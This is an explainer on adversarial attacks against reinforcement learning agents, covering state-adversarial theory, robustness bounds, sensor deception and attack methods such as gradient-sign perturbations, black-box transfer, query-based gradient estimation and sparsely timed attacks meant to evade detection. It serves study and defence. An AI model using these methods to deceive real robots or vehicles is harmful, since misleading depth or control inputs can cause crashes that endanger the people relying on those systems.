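The score of 0.49 is consistent with the earlier experiments, where a direction from a single Pong screen ruined a whole episode. A direction can ruin an episode without being the most sensitive one on every screen, as long as it shifts the Q-values the same way on enough screens and by more than the gap between the actions.

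## Adversarial observations and the worst-case adversary

The attacks on Pong in the last section falsified only the agent's view of the game. They did not change the ball's actual position or speed, or how the console counted points. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) describes such situations with a modified Markov decision process, called state-adversarial. With this model, one can calculate how much a policy loses under the worst false observations, and ask whether some policy is best against them.

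### True states and false observations

The new process adds two things to the ordinary one. The perturbation set B(s) contains every observation that the adversary may show when the true state is s. The adversary itself is a rule ν (nu) that picks one of them. A time step then runs as follows:

1. The environment is in state s.
2. The adversary, which knows s and the agent's policy, shows the agent ν(s).
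3. The agent draws an action a from π(a | ν(s)).
4. The reward and the next state follow from a and the true state s.

Zhang and colleagues give the example of a car that plans its route from GPS readings. An error of a few metres in the reading does not move the car, but it may cause the car to plan a route into a wall. Here B(s) would contain all positions within the receiver's margin of error. In most experiments, B(s) is a norm ball, the set of all observations within a distance ε (the perturbation budget) of the true one. For Atari games, ε is often 1/255 in the maximum norm, which allows each pixel to change by at most one brightness level.

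Three older models resemble the one in which an adversary falsifies the agent's observations. In a robust Markov decision process, the agent sees the true state, but the transition probabilities may be the worst in some set. This suits a robot whose limbs turn out heavier than its designers assumed. In a Markov game, an opponent acts in the world and changes the true state, as the other paddle does in Pong. A partially observable Markov decision process is the closest, because the agent also receives imperfect observations. But that process draws them from fixed probabilities, like sensor noise, whereas the worst adversary's false observations change when the agent's policy changes.

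With a frozen adversary, the agent faces a partially observable process, as Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021) point out in *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*. This is harder than playing against a frozen opponent in a Markov game, which is an ordinary decision problem. However, Han, Su and colleagues (2022) note in *What is the Solution for State-Adversarial Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning?* that the problem stays as easy as the original if the frozen adversary only relabels the states, giving each one a different false name. The agent can then learn the new names, which it can't do if one observation stands for several states.

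### Finding the worst adversary

For a fixed policy and a fixed adversary, the calculation is simple, because the two together amount to a single policy. The value under the worst adversary, ṽ(s), obeys a similar equation with a minimum in it:

ṽ(s) = min over ŝ in B(s) of Σₐ π(a | ŝ) Σₛ′ p(s′ | s, a) [ R(s, a, s′) + γ ṽ(s′) ]

The agent's action depends on the false observation ŝ, and everything else depends on the true state s. Because the equation includes ṽ(s′), the adversary's worst-case choice also depends on future rewards. The adversary may let the agent win a small reward now if this leads to a state where the adversary can do more damage.

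To solve the equation, one starts from any guess for ṽ and repeatedly applies the right-hand side to every state. Each sweep multiplies the largest error by at most γ, so with γ at 0.99, 459 sweeps reduce it to at most a hundredth of its initial size. Pong has too many states for this, just as it has too many for a table of values, so real attackers have to approximate.

From the adversary's side, the task is an ordinary Markov decision process. The states are the same, an "action" is the false observation to show, and the reward is the agent's reward with the sign reversed. A large penalty for showing anything outside B(s) enforces the rules. Since the agent's policy is fixed, it becomes part of the environment:

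p̂(s′ | s, ŝ) = Σₐ π(a | ŝ) p(s′ | s, a)

In a finite problem, standard theory then guarantees that a single adversary is the worst possible in every state, and that it needs no memory or randomness. An attacker can also train such an adversary by reinforcement learning without access to the agent's network.

*Optimal Attack and Defense for Reinforcement Learning* (McMahan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) extends this result to adversaries that can also alter the true state, the action or the reward. In a finite problem, the time needed to compute the best attack grows polynomially with the problem's size. But if the adversary can falsify observations, even approximating the best defence is NP-hard, so an efficient method would also solve a large class of problems that have no known efficient solution. The agent must choose one response to each observation without knowing the true state.

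### Three states in a ring

An example from Zhang and colleagues' 2020 paper shows how adversarial observations affect a policy. Three states form a ring, and in each the agent can stay or move to the next, from S1 to S2, S2 to S3, and S3 back to S1. It earns a reward of 1 for moving from S1 to S2 or for staying in S2 or S3, and 0 for any other action.

Without an adversary, the best policy is to leave S1 and stay in the other two states. This earns 1 at every step, for a discounted return of 100 when γ = 0.99. Suppose the adversary can show the agent any of the three states at any time. It can show S2 when the agent is in S1, so the agent stays, and S1 when the agent is in S2 or S3, so the agent leaves and earns no further reward.

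Six of the eight deterministic policies stay in some states and move on in others, and all six lose all their reward in this way. The other two take the same action in every state, so the adversary can't affect them. The table gives the values under the worst adversary. The last two rows are not in the paper but follow from the same rules.

| Policy | Start in S1 | Start in S2 | Start in S3 |
|---|---|---|---|
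| Leave S1, stay in S2 and S3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always stay | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Always move on | 33.7 | 33.0 | 33.3 |
| Toss a coin | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Stay with probability 0.9 | 60.7 | 65.9 | 63.4 |
| Stay with probability 0.99 | 42.8 | 85.1 | 71.1 |

No deterministic policy does at least as well as the coin toss in all three states. In an ordinary Markov decision process this can't happen, because for every random policy some deterministic one is at least as good everywhere. The coin toss works because the agent ignores what it sees and still does the right thing half the time in every state. Staying with probability 0.9 does even better in all three states.

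The ring also has no policy that is best in every state. Such a policy would have to be worth 100 in S2 and S3, because always staying achieves that. It would therefore have to stay with certainty in S2, even when the adversary shows S1. But then it would also stay when it really is in S1, where staying earns nothing and the coin toss is worth 50.

The ring's adversary is extreme because it can show the agent any observation. Zhang and colleagues introduce B(s) to limit the adversary, since an unlimited one can make the problem trivial. But the conflict can arise even with a much weaker adversary, whenever it can show the same observation in two states that call for different actions. The conflict doesn't require a neural network either. The 2021 paper finds the same weakness in a small gridworld where the agent's values are exact.

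The proof covers only policies without memory. If the agent remembers its rewards and the adversary cannot alter them, the agent can stay once, move on once if staying earned nothing, and stay from then on. This policy has a value of 99 from S1 and 100 from the other two states, whatever the adversary shows.

Another option is to maximise the worst-case value averaged over the possible starting states, rather than seek a policy that is best in every state. Han and colleagues do this for teams in which each agent has its own adversary, and prove that a policy with the highest average exists if the numbers of states and actions are finite. In the ring, if episodes are equally likely to begin in any of the three states, the best policy is always to stay, which gives an average of 66.7. If every episode begins in S1, the best policy is to stay with a probability of about 0.9. Policies that respond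 to the observation can't do better, because the adversary can show the same state at every step.

### If nearby states share a best action

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Q-learning with Bellman Infinity-error*, argue that such conflicts are rare. Under their consistency assumption, every state within ε of s has the same best action as s, where "best" means best without an adversary. If this holds, the ordinary optimal policy is also the best one under attack, in every state, because the best action for any false state the adversary shows is also the best action for the true one. An agent with the correct Q-values therefore never makes a mistake.

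DQN also aims to learn those Q-values, yet its agents fail under attack. Li and colleagues attribute this to the way training measures error. Standard training minimises the average Bellman error (the expected error in the Q-learning update) over the states the agent visits. This average can be small even if there are large errors in tiny regions of the state space.

Suppose each state is a number between 0 and 1, ε is 0.01, and the network chooses correctly except in 50 evenly spaced intervals, each a millionth wide. It errs in only 0.005 per cent of states, so without an adversary it plays almost perfectly. But every state lies within about 0.01 of one of these intervals, so the adversary can cause a mistake anywhere. Li and colleagues prove that a Q-function can be this fragile however small its average error is, even if the errors are squared or raised to any higher power before averaging.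 In their example, limiting the largest error removes the problem, except near the point where the best action changes.

An agent can't measure its distance from the correct Q-values, because it doesn't know them. It can estimate its Bellman error, and the largest error in Q is at most 1/(1 − γ) times the largest Bellman error. With γ at 0.99, that factor is 100. In Pong, the estimated gap in action values for a one-step delay is 0.008. To guarantee the right choice between two actions separated by that gap, an agent would have to keep its Bellman error below 0.00004 everywhere. A network may still choose correctly without meeting this condition.

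Li and colleagues trained agents on four Atari games with three measures of Bellman error: the average (L1), the root mean square (L2) and an approximation of the largest (L∞). They then used repeated gradient steps to search for harmful changes of at most 1/255 per pixel. Each table entry gives the score without the attack, then with it.

| Game | L1 | L2 | L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 21.0 → −21.0 | 21.0 → −21.0 | 21.0 → 21.0 |
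| Freeway | 33.9 → 0.0 | 21.8 → 21.7 | 33.3 → 33.2 |
| Bank Heist | 1,325.5 → 27.0 | 1,314.5 → 18.5 | 1,356.0 → 1,356.5 |
| Road Runner | 43,795 → 0 | 30,620 → 0 | 49,500 → 48,230 |

The results fit the theory, except in *Freeway*, where the L2 agent played worse but lost nothing to the attack. They don't show that the choice of norm alone made the difference, because the L∞ agents were also trained on attacked screens, using the worst observation within ε of each real one. When Li and colleagues kept this training but gave every example in a batch equal weight, the attacked scores were still 20.7 in *Pong* and 36,760 in *Road Runner*. When they trained only on the worst example in each batch, the attacked score in *Road Runner* was just 24,540. Training on attacked screens therefore seems to explain most of the gain.

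### How plausible the assumption is

Taken literally, the consistency assumption is very strong. If a chain of steps, each no longer than ε, connects every pair of states, the best action stays the same along each chain, so one action is best everywhere.

This argument doesn't apply to Atari screens because there are gaps between them. When the ball moves by one pixel, some pixels change by far more than 1/255, and the images in between never occur in play. The assumption then only requires that no altered image lie within 1/255 of two real screens that call for different actions. That is plausible and consistent with the scores above.

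A robot's joint angles and speeds have no such gaps. Li and colleagues argue that exceptions are still rare. They prove that, if the Q-values are continuous almost everywhere, every exception lies within ε of a tie between best actions or of a jump in the values. They estimate that these exceptions have a volume of around ε^d in d dimensions, but prove this only for continuous Q-values with finitely many ties. In two or more dimensions, isolated ties can't form a border between a region where "left" is best and one where "right" is best, so in a connected state space, this proof again covers only the case where a single action is best everywhere.

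If the best action changes, the ties form a surface, and the exceptions fill a layer about 2ε thick around it. With 17 readings, each scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and ε at 0.05, the exceptions around a single tied point fill 10^−17 of the space, while a flat layer across the middle fills a tenth of it. If the values are continuous, a single mistake close to a tie loses little reward, though an adversary can cause many such mistakes and the losses add up, as in Pong. If the values jump, as they do at the edge of a cliff, one wrong action can lose a lot of reward.

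A later version, *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning with Infinity Measurement Error* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), drops the assumption and instead lets the adversary show only states that have the same best action as the true one. In the ring, the adversary could then only swap S2 and S3, and the ordinary best policy would keep its value of 100. The theorem now holds without a special assumption about the environment, but only because the new rule excludes the deceptions that cause the conflict. The claim that the restriction makes little difference in practice rests on the same argument about rare exceptions.

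In *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization*, Li, Lv and colleagues (2025) found that training against an adversary lowered the natural return on four simulated robots, by 32 per cent for the Hopper, 56 for the Walker2d, 68 for the Ant and 72 for the HalfCheetah. If robustness and ordinary performance really go together, these losses should be avoidable. Li and colleagues argue that the best policy is the same with and without the adversary, but that the strongest adversary creates many mediocre policies where gradient training gets stuck. The two aims may also conflict. These robots choose forces on a continuous scale, and the best force usually shifts a little with every change in the readings. Almost any false reading then has a different best action from the true one, so the theorem would cover hardly any attacks.

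### A limit on the damage

Even without an optimal policy, one can limit how much a given policy loses. The total variation distance D between two action distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same set of actions. It is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they have no action in common. Zhang and colleagues prove that in every state

v(s) − ṽ(s) ≤ α × max D( π(· | s), π(· | ŝ) ), with α = 2 [ 1 + γ/(1 − γ)² ] × R_max

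The maximum covers all states s and all false observations ŝ in B(s), and R_max is the size of the largest reward. With γ at 0.99, α is 19,802 times R_max. But every value lies between −100 and 100 times R_max, so two values can differ by at most 200 times R_max. The bound therefore gives no information once D exceeds 200/19,802, or about 1 per cent. If a policy moves the paddle up with probability 0.52 on the true screen and 0.50 on a false one, D already exceeds this limit. With γ at 0.9, the limit is 11 per cent.

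For an agent that always takes the action with the highest Q-value, D is either 0 or 1. If a single allowed observation changes the action in a single state, even one the agent never visits, the bound is useless.

The large constant is only partly due to loose mathematics. If D is at most δ, the attack changes the action with probability at most δ at each step, and in the worst case one changed action spoils all later rewards. Adding up these losses gives a bound of 2δ / [ (1 − γ)(1 − γ(1 − δ)) ] times R_max. This bound never exceeds 200 times R_max, but even for δ = 0.01 it is about 100 times R_max, or half the possible range. Small changes in behaviour can cause losses this large only in environments where a single mistake does lasting damage. In most others, both bounds greatly overestimate the loss.

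In *Pruning Cannot Hurt Robustness*, Pedley, Etheridge and colleagues (2025) use the same constant but replace the maximum over states with an average over the states the agent visits. They also bound D using the network's Lipschitz constant L. For a policy that gives probabilities to a finite set of actions, D is at most Lε/4, so with γ at 0.99 the result is informative only if Lε is below about 0.04. For the earlier ten-layer example, where L may be as high as 1,024, ε would have to be below 0.00004. Pedley and colleagues acknowledge that their global bound can be loose in practice. They prove that removing weights from a trained network never raises the bound, but reducing the bound does not guarantee that the actual loss falls.

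The theorem is more useful as a guide to training, because it suggests keeping the action probabilities similar across B(s). Zhang and colleagues derive a smoothness penalty from this idea.

### Norm balls and real deception

All of these results depend on what B(s) contains, and a norm ball is a doubtful model of real deception. It allows the adversary to change each of 28,224 pixels separately at every step, which requires access to the data between the camera and the network. An adversary without that access might put a sticker on a road sign or shine a light into the lens. These attacks change some pixels too much to fit inside a small ball in the maximum norm.

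Distance is also a poor measure of what a change hides. Suppose the ball in Pong covers eight pixels and differs from the background by 0.5 in each. Erasing it is a change with Euclidean length 1.4. Brightening the whole screen by 0.01 hides nothing but has length 1.7. A Euclidean budget of 1.5 would therefore let the adversary erase the ball but not brighten the screen. Under the maximum norm, erasing the ball is the larger change, at 0.5 compared with 0.01, but a budget small enough to prevent it also excludes every high-contrast sticker, however small.

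Zhang and colleagues allow B(s) to be any set of states, not just a norm ball, and the equation for ṽ and the bound on lost value hold for all such sets. In McMahan and colleagues' version, the set can depend on both the true state and the genuine observation, and can reflect what is physically possible, what looks similar or what would risk detection. In practice, a norm ball is easy for a gradient method to search, because when a step leaves the ball, the method can move the point back to the edge. Searching all the ways a sticker could look on a road sign is harder because it requires a model of stickers, lighting and cameras.

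A ball is a reasonable choice for some sensors. If a manufacturer guarantees each reading to within a certain error, the allowed readings form a ball in the maximum norm once each is scaled by its tolerance. The worst case over this ball covers every combination of errors, with or without an attacker. This assumption is very cautious, since independent errors rarely all point in the most harmful direction at once.

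If an agent fails when each pixel changes by at most 1/255, it also fails against any adversary that can make those changes and others. Passing this norm-ball test doesn't rule out failure against a sticker, which can change some pixels by much more than 1/255.

Larger and more realistic sets also make the consistency assumption harder to defend. If the adversary can erase the ball from all four frames, a screen with the ball above the paddle, where the agent should move up, can become identical to one with the ball below it, where the agent should move down. As in the ring, no policy without memory can then respond correctly to both, however well its network reads the screen.

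## Telling a misreading network from a fragile policy and a deceived sensor

An erased ball is only one of several possible causes of a lost point, and each needs a different repair.

When an agent that plays Pong through a camera pointed at the screen misses the ball, the fault may lie in the network, the policy or the sensor. A misreading network puts the ball in the wrong place even though the image is good. With a fragile policy, the network locates the ball to within a pixel, but the agent habitually meets it with the very edge of the paddle, so one pixel of error loses the point. With a deceived sensor, something such as a reflection on the glass hides the ball, and nobody looking at the image could say where it is.

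In their 2021 paper, Zhang and colleagues identify two of these faults: vulnerability in the function approximator, and an "intrinsic weakness" of the policy that remains even when the agent extracts perfect features. Their model does not represent the sensor separately and treats every false observation alike, whether an attacker altered the pixels or a camera failed.

### A table that leads into a trap

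Zhang and colleagues demonstrate the fragile policy in a gridworld, a small board of cells. The agent receives a reward of 1 for reaching the target, which ends the game, and −1 for each visit to a trap. It keeps exact values in a table, so it has no network that could be fooled. Without an adversary, it walks straight to the target. An adversary that can report a neighbouring cell in place of the true one makes the agent enter a trap repeatedly and never reach the target. The undiscounted total reward falls without limit, but with the paper's discount factor of 0.9, the return can't fall below −10.

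An error of one cell does so much harm because the right action can change from one cell to the next. Suppose the safe route passes a trap on its left and turns left just beyond it. If the agent's reported position is one cell too far along, the agent will turn early and step into the trap, even though the table gave the correct action for the reported cell.

The deceived sensor does not fully explain this failure, because an agent receiving the same false reports could have done much better, even though no reader could recover the true cell from a single one. Zhang and colleagues ran the SARSOP solver on the gridworld with the same adversary, and it found a policy with memory that earned close to the full reward. This policy is a finite-state controller. *Robustness Analysis of POMDP Policies to Observation Perturbations* (Kraske, Ho and colleagues, 2026) defines such a controller as a set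 of memory states, each with its own action. The next observation determines which memory state follows. Eight memory states were enough for the gridworld.

### What memory adds

Memory helps because an agent facing an adversary with a fixed rule has a partially observable problem, in which the best action generally depends on everything the agent has seen and done. According to *Memoryless Policy Iteration for Episodic POMDPs* (2025), the agent can replace this history with a belief, a list of the probabilities of all the states given the history. After taking action a and receiving observation o, it updates its belief b:

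b′(s′) ∝ O(o | s′) × Σₛ p(s′ | s, a) b(s)

Here O(o | s′) is the probability that the adversary shows o when the true state is s′, and ∝ means that the agent rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

Suppose three cells lie in a row, and the adversary reports "2" in cells 1 and 3 and "3" in cell 2. The agent knows it was in cell 1 and tries to move right, which works 80 per cent of the time. If it now receives "2", it must be in cell 1 or cell 3. It can't have reached cell 3 in one move, so it is still in cell 1. An agent without memory has to respond to "2" the same way in cells 1 and 3.

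Memory can help even against an adversary that adapts. In the ring of three states, an agent that always starts in S1 can move on once and then stay forever, ignoring all observations. This earns the full return of 100, compared with about 61 for the best policy without memory.

This works only because the agent knows where it starts. *Epsilon-Nash Equilibria in History-Dependent SA-MDPs* (Kaplowitz, Bohnet Zurcher and colleagues, 2026) uses the same ring to prove that even with memory there may be no policy that is best from every starting state. The conflict arises at the first step, when the agent has nothing to remember.

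An adversary can use memory too. Kaplowitz and colleagues built a two-step game in which the agent's value is 0.25 if neither side has memory. If both do, the value falls to 0, because the adversary can fit its false reports to the agent's first action. But memory on both sides helped the agent in the Atari game *Freeway*, which they solved almost exactly over 12 decisions. Their version had two possible starting screens, similar enough for the adversary to pass one off as the other. The agent's value was 0.857 without an adversary and 0.759 under attack when neither side had memory. When both had memory, it was 0.817, a recovery of about 59 per cent of the loss.

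Uncertainty about the starting screen had to be added because, from the standard start, one fixed sequence of moves was optimal. An agent can play that sequence without looking at the screen, so a false screen can't mislead it.

Exact solutions like these exist only for small problems. Kraske and colleagues note that finding the best policy under partial observability is NP-hard when the number of steps is limited and undecidable in the worst case. Larger agents instead use recurrent networks, which carry a learned summary of the past from one step to the next.

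### How much smoothing can repair

Changes of at most 1/255 per pixel can make an ordinary Pong agent lose every point. In 2020, Zhang and colleagues trained an agent with a smoothness penalty, which encourages the network to prefer the same action for every image within that limit. Attacks of the same size did not lower this agent's score of 21.

The penalty did not give the agent memory or any new information about the game. An agent could score perfectly on the altered images as long as its network's output stayed steady, and people can't see the alterations. These facts suggest that the fault lies in the network. The 2021 paper also identifies the function approximator as the likely main weakness in Atari games.

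Smoothing helped the Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot with 11 sensor readings, much less. In the 2021 experiments, the adversary could change each scaled reading by up to 0.075. For each method, Zhang and colleagues trained 21 agents and reported the one with median robustness. The attacked return is that agent's lowest return under six kinds of attack.

| Hopper agent | Natural return | Attacked return |
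|---|---|---|
| No defence | 3,167 | 636 |
| Smoothing | 3,705 | 1,076 |
| Training against an adversary | 2,559 | 976 |
| Memory | 3,060 | 784 |
| Memory and training against an adversary | 3,487 | 1,224 |
| Memory, training against an adversary and smoothing | 3,291 | 1,772 |

The smoothed agent kept less than a third of its natural return under attack. Zhang and colleagues tried increasingly strong smoothing, but no setting matched their agents trained against a learned adversary, and the strongest smoothing reduced the natural return to 1,436. A hopping robot probably has to correct small tilts, which it can't do if it responds the same way to all similar readings.

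They conclude that a robust function approximator can be insufficient, and that the policy is the remaining weakness. The table supports this only in part. Without memory, the agent trained against an adversary did slightly worse than the smoothed agent, although the paper's text ranks it higher. Only agents with both memory and adversarial training beat smoothing, and returns varied widely between episodes (the standard deviation for the smoothed agent was 791). Memory added little without adversarial training. An agent may need false readings during training to learn how to use its memory.

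The results were different for the ant, which has 111 readings. Smoothing alone gave a return of 2,511 under attack, while memory and adversarial training without smoothing gave only 716. Combining all three gave 3,765. The network seems to be the larger problem in the ant, but the policy could still be improved after smoothing.

### Stripes that mislead a depth camera

A stereo camera has two lenses side by side, and a nearby object shifts more between the two images than a distant one. If the lenses are a distance B apart and have a focal length of f pixels, an object that shifts by d pixels is at a distance of

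Z = f × B / d

If the focal length f is 1,000 pixels and the cameras are a distance B of 0.12 metres apart, a shift d of 12 pixels means the object is 10 metres away. To find d, the software matches a patch in the left image to one in the right. On a surface with stripes that repeat every 6 pixels, several patches match almost equally well. If the software matches the patch to a neighbouring stripe, it measures a shift of 6 or 18 pixels, and the object appears to be 20 or 6.7 metres away.

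*DoubleStar* (2021), an earlier study of attacks on depth cameras, explains that most matching algorithms look for similar shapes and colours in plausible positions, without a higher-level understanding of the scene. Such an algorithm may place part of a striped car in front of the rest, a mistake people don't usually make.

In *Illusion of Depth* (2026), Bhupathiraju, Ishizue and colleagues used simple repeating patterns to control the distances that stereo systems reported. The patterns misled three neural models, two commercial cameras and two classical matching algorithms, which contain no neural network. On one camera, the ZED2, obstacles appeared up to 20 metres farther away or 12 metres closer than they were. In driving tests, the false distance triggered emergency braking. *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (University of Florida,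 2026) reports that fences and other regularly spaced objects can cause the same error without an attacker.

The classical algorithms failed too, so the sensitivity of neural networks can't be the whole explanation. Bhupathiraju and colleagues trace the weakness to how stereo cameras sample pixels and are calibrated. A driving policy that receives only the computed distances would get wrong values even if its own network were insensitive to small changes in its input.

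Thermal cameras on drones and vehicles have a similar weakness. Heat sources can make them miss real obstacles or detect ones that aren't there, according to the University of Florida's *Thermal cameras used in drones and robots can be tricked by heat* (2026).

### Checks that locate the fault

One check is to give the policy the true features, such as the exact positions of the ball and paddles, instead of the network's estimates. If the agent then plays well, the fault was in the network or the sensor. If it still fails, the policy is at fault.

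Pong agents have failed a version of this check. The computer opponent follows the ball up and down, so its paddle is a good guide to the ball's height. *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) found that agents learn to watch that paddle instead of the ball. *Better Decisions through the Right Causal World Model* (2025) notes that this happens even to agents that receive an accurate list of objects instead of pixels.

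In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025), Blüml, Tatai and colleagues exposed such shortcuts by making games easier. In their version of Pong, the opponent stands still while the ball travels towards the agent. Across 17 Atari games, every type of agent did worse on the modified versions. Performance fell least, by about 20 per cent, for a type that works with objects. In a separate test, 128 people adapted far better.

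For an agent that sees only pixels, the shortcut could count as either fault. Its network may misread the screen by never computing the ball's position, or it may compute the position and the policy may ignore it. The agent misses the same balls in both cases. Maps of the pixels that influence its decisions don't distinguish the two, because they highlight the ball and both paddles.

Another check is to build a small version of the problem and replace the network with a table, as in the gridworld. If the table-based agent fails under the same kind of false observation, a better network alone won't be enough. In a small problem, one can also measure the policy's margin with the method of Kraske and colleagues, which finds the largest error δ in the sensor's assumed probabilities for which the return stays above a chosen threshold. If a sensor should report the right room 90 per cent of the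 time, a δ of 0.05 allows that figure to drop to 85 per cent. A larger δ never raises the worst-case return, so the method can find the limit by repeatedly halving the interval that contains it. It handles problems with tens of thousands of states, which is far too few for camera images. A small version can also leave out whatever made the original hard to read, so a table that succeeds there doesn't prove that the network was at fault.

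The quickest check is to show the same observation to a person or to a different algorithm. This works well for Pong's pixel noise and for a robot that receives an altered camera image. If the person reads the image correctly, the image contained the information and the robot's network missed it. A second network is a less reliable check, because adversarial examples often transfer between networks. Bhupathiraju and colleagues' classical algorithms are more informative because they work differently from the neural models.

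For *3D Visual Illusion Depth Estimation*, Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025) collected almost 3,000 scenes with flat pictures that look three-dimensional to people. The pictures also fooled depth models that used one camera, two cameras or several views. A person and a model can therefore agree on such a scene and both be wrong, and only a separate distance measurement would reveal the error.

The line between sensor and network also depends on what counts as part of the agent. In the stereo experiments, both lenses recorded the stripes accurately, and the error arose when the software matched the images. The agent receives false data from its sensor if a commercial camera does the matching internally, but it misreads two accurate images if its own network does the matching. Some of the information needed to catch the error is available, since the defence that Bhupathiraju and colleagues propose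 uses the similarity scores of the possible matches to detect and suppress false depths.

A fragile policy and a deceived sensor can also cause an accident together. In the GPS example from Zhang and colleagues, either a more accurate receiver or a route a few metres further from the wall would prevent the car from hitting it.

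## How misleading observations are found and what they cost the agent

For a Pong agent or a walking robot, researchers have to search for harmful observations, and their methods may miss the worst ones. The agent's return under such an attack is therefore an upper limit on its return under the worst adversary. The methods differ in what they optimise and how much access to the agent they need.

### One gradient step

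The simplest method is the fast gradient sign method, which earlier work had used to fool classifiers. Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, applied it to trained agents. With a classifier, the attacker raises the network's error on the correct label. An agent has no correct labels, so Huang and colleagues assumed that its preferred action a* is the right one and used the loss

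J = −log π(a* | o)

which grows as the probability of that action falls. The false observation is

ô = o + ε × sign(∇J)

where ∇J is the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, and the sign function turns each of its entries into +1 or −1. Every pixel moves by ε in the direction that makes the preferred action less likely, just as in the calculation for a single linear unit.

A DQN agent always takes the action with the highest Q-value, so a tiny change to the pixels almost never alters its choice, and the gradient of that choice with respect to the pixels is zero almost everywhere. To get a usable gradient, the attacker converts the Q-values into probabilities proportional to e^Q, though the agent still takes the action with the highest Q-value.

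Huang and colleagues attacked agents that played *Chopper Command*, *Pong*, *Seaquest* and *Space Invaders*. They trained the agents with DQN and with A3C and TRPO, which both train a network to output action probabilities. For each game and algorithm, they trained five agents, kept up to three of the best, and averaged the scores over ten games. With pixel values between 0 and 1, a change of 0.001 per pixel often cut the score by half or more. All three algorithms produced vulnerable agents, but those trained with DQN were the most sensitive, especially in *Pong*, *Seaquest* and *Space Invaders*.

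"Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies" also reports attacks that concentrate the same total change in fewer pixels. A change of 0.001 per pixel adds up to about 28 across a Pong input, enough to turn 28 black pixels white. For a given total, these attacks lowered the scores most. In one Pong example, the best change was to draw a fake ball below the real one. A person looking at the screen would also see two balls, so this failure differs from misreading invisible noise.

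### Access to the image and the network

Huang and colleagues point out that converting the altered screen to an ordinary 8-bit image removes a change of 0.001 per pixel. An attacker would therefore have to change the pixel values after the agent's software converts the image to decimals and before the network receives them.

*Characterizing Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Xiao, Peng and colleagues, 2019) suggests that an attacker could alter an agent's input by putting malware in the program that processes the camera's images or by interfering with the wireless link between a robot and its computer. A link that carries 8-bit images would erase a change of 0.001, so a change that small would require the malware. But someone who can install malware there might also be able to change the agent's actions directly. *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Wang and colleagues,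 2025) lists actions as a separate target, along with rewards, the environment and the policy itself.

The result for 0.001 is therefore better evidence of the networks' sensitivity than of a practical threat. Rounding does not remove the weakness, though, because changes of one full brightness level also make an ordinary Pong agent lose every point.

The attacker doesn't always need the network's weights. Huang and colleagues also computed the changes on a substitute agent they had trained on the same game, then applied them to the target's observations. This black-box attack did less damage than one with full access, and less still when a different algorithm had trained the substitute. It still lowered the score significantly in most games, especially with larger changes. When the attacker altered only a few pixels, changes computed on a substitute from another algorithm usually worked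 almost as well as those computed on the target's own network.

If the attacker can't train in the same game but can query the target, it can copy the target's behaviour. Xiao and colleagues recorded a target's Q-values for a set of screens, trained a second network to reproduce them, and attacked that network. The attacker can also estimate the target's gradient directly by raising and lowering each pixel slightly and comparing the outputs. This takes two queries per pixel, or 56,448 for one Pong input, which is almost 850,000 queries a second at 15 decisions a second. Xiao and colleagues reduced the number by concentrating on areas where the first few pixels they tested had large gradients, but they still consider the method too slow for real time. It becomes fast enough if the attacker computes a change from a few frames and reuses it on later ones. This is consistent with Korkmaz's finding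 that a single fixed change can ruin a whole game.

### Which wrong action to cause

The fast gradient sign method pushes the agent away from its preferred action but doesn't select the action the agent takes instead, which may be nearly as good.

Value-guided attacks look for an observation that leads to a bad action. Many algorithms train two networks together, an actor that chooses actions and a critic that estimates their value. The attacker searches for the false observation ŝ that minimises

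Q(s, π(ŝ))

The critic receives the true state s, and only the actor receives the observation ŝ. The attacker finds the gradient by working backwards from the critic's output, through the actor, to the observation. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses this kind of attack on HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner.

This attack depends on the critic, which has learned mainly from actions that the agent normally takes. A search for the lowest value can lead to an unusual action that the critic wrongly rates as terrible. An attack called Robust Sarsa therefore trains a separate, more robust value network. Both versions still leave out everything the attacker will do later, because Q(s, a) is the return if the agent takes one action and then follows its normal policy.

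The maximal action difference attack (MAD) needs the policy network but no critic to estimate values. It searches for the observation that changes the policy's output most, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the action probabilities for s and ŝ. If a robot's policy draws its forces from a normal distribution with a fixed spread σ, this divergence is the squared distance between the two average forces, divided by 2σ². The divergence is at its minimum at the true observation, so its gradient there is zero and the search has to start at a slightly different point. MAD's weakness is that the largest change in action is not necessarily the most harmful.

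### When a wrong action matters

Many wrong actions don't reduce the agent's reward. Suppose the ball in Pong will arrive in 40 decisions and the paddle has to move 10 steps up to meet it. Each wrong move uses up two decisions, one to make it and one to undo it. The agent can make 15 wrong moves and still reach the ball, but a sixteenth loses the point. If the ball is only 10 decisions away, a single wrong move loses the point.

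Lin, Hong and colleagues (2017), in *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, used this fact to attack less often, which makes an attack harder to detect. Finding the best moments exactly is hopeless, because an episode of 1,000 steps has 2^1,000 possible schedules. They instead measured how strongly the agent prefers its favourite action to its least favourite:

c(s) = max π(a | s) − min π(a | s)

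The attacker acts only when c exceeds a threshold, and searches for a small change to the observation that makes the agent choose its least preferred action. In a Pong example, an attack at step 25, when the ball was far away, had no effect on the reward. An attack at step 84 made the paddle go down instead of up, and the agent missed the ball.

Across five Atari games, attacking 25 per cent of the steps did as much damage on average as attacking all of them. Each pixel changed by at most about 0.007, or nearly two brightness levels. The rule uses the agent's own preferences to identify important decisions, so it is only as reliable as those preferences. It can also miss gradual attacks, such as the 16 wrong moves above, where no single decision looks important.

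Errors can also build up because the agent's actions determine what it sees next, whereas a classifier's mistake on one photograph doesn't affect the next photograph. A robot that misreads its tilt takes a wrong step, and its next reading comes from a posture that may have been rare in training. The network is then more likely to err again, even if the attacker does nothing more.

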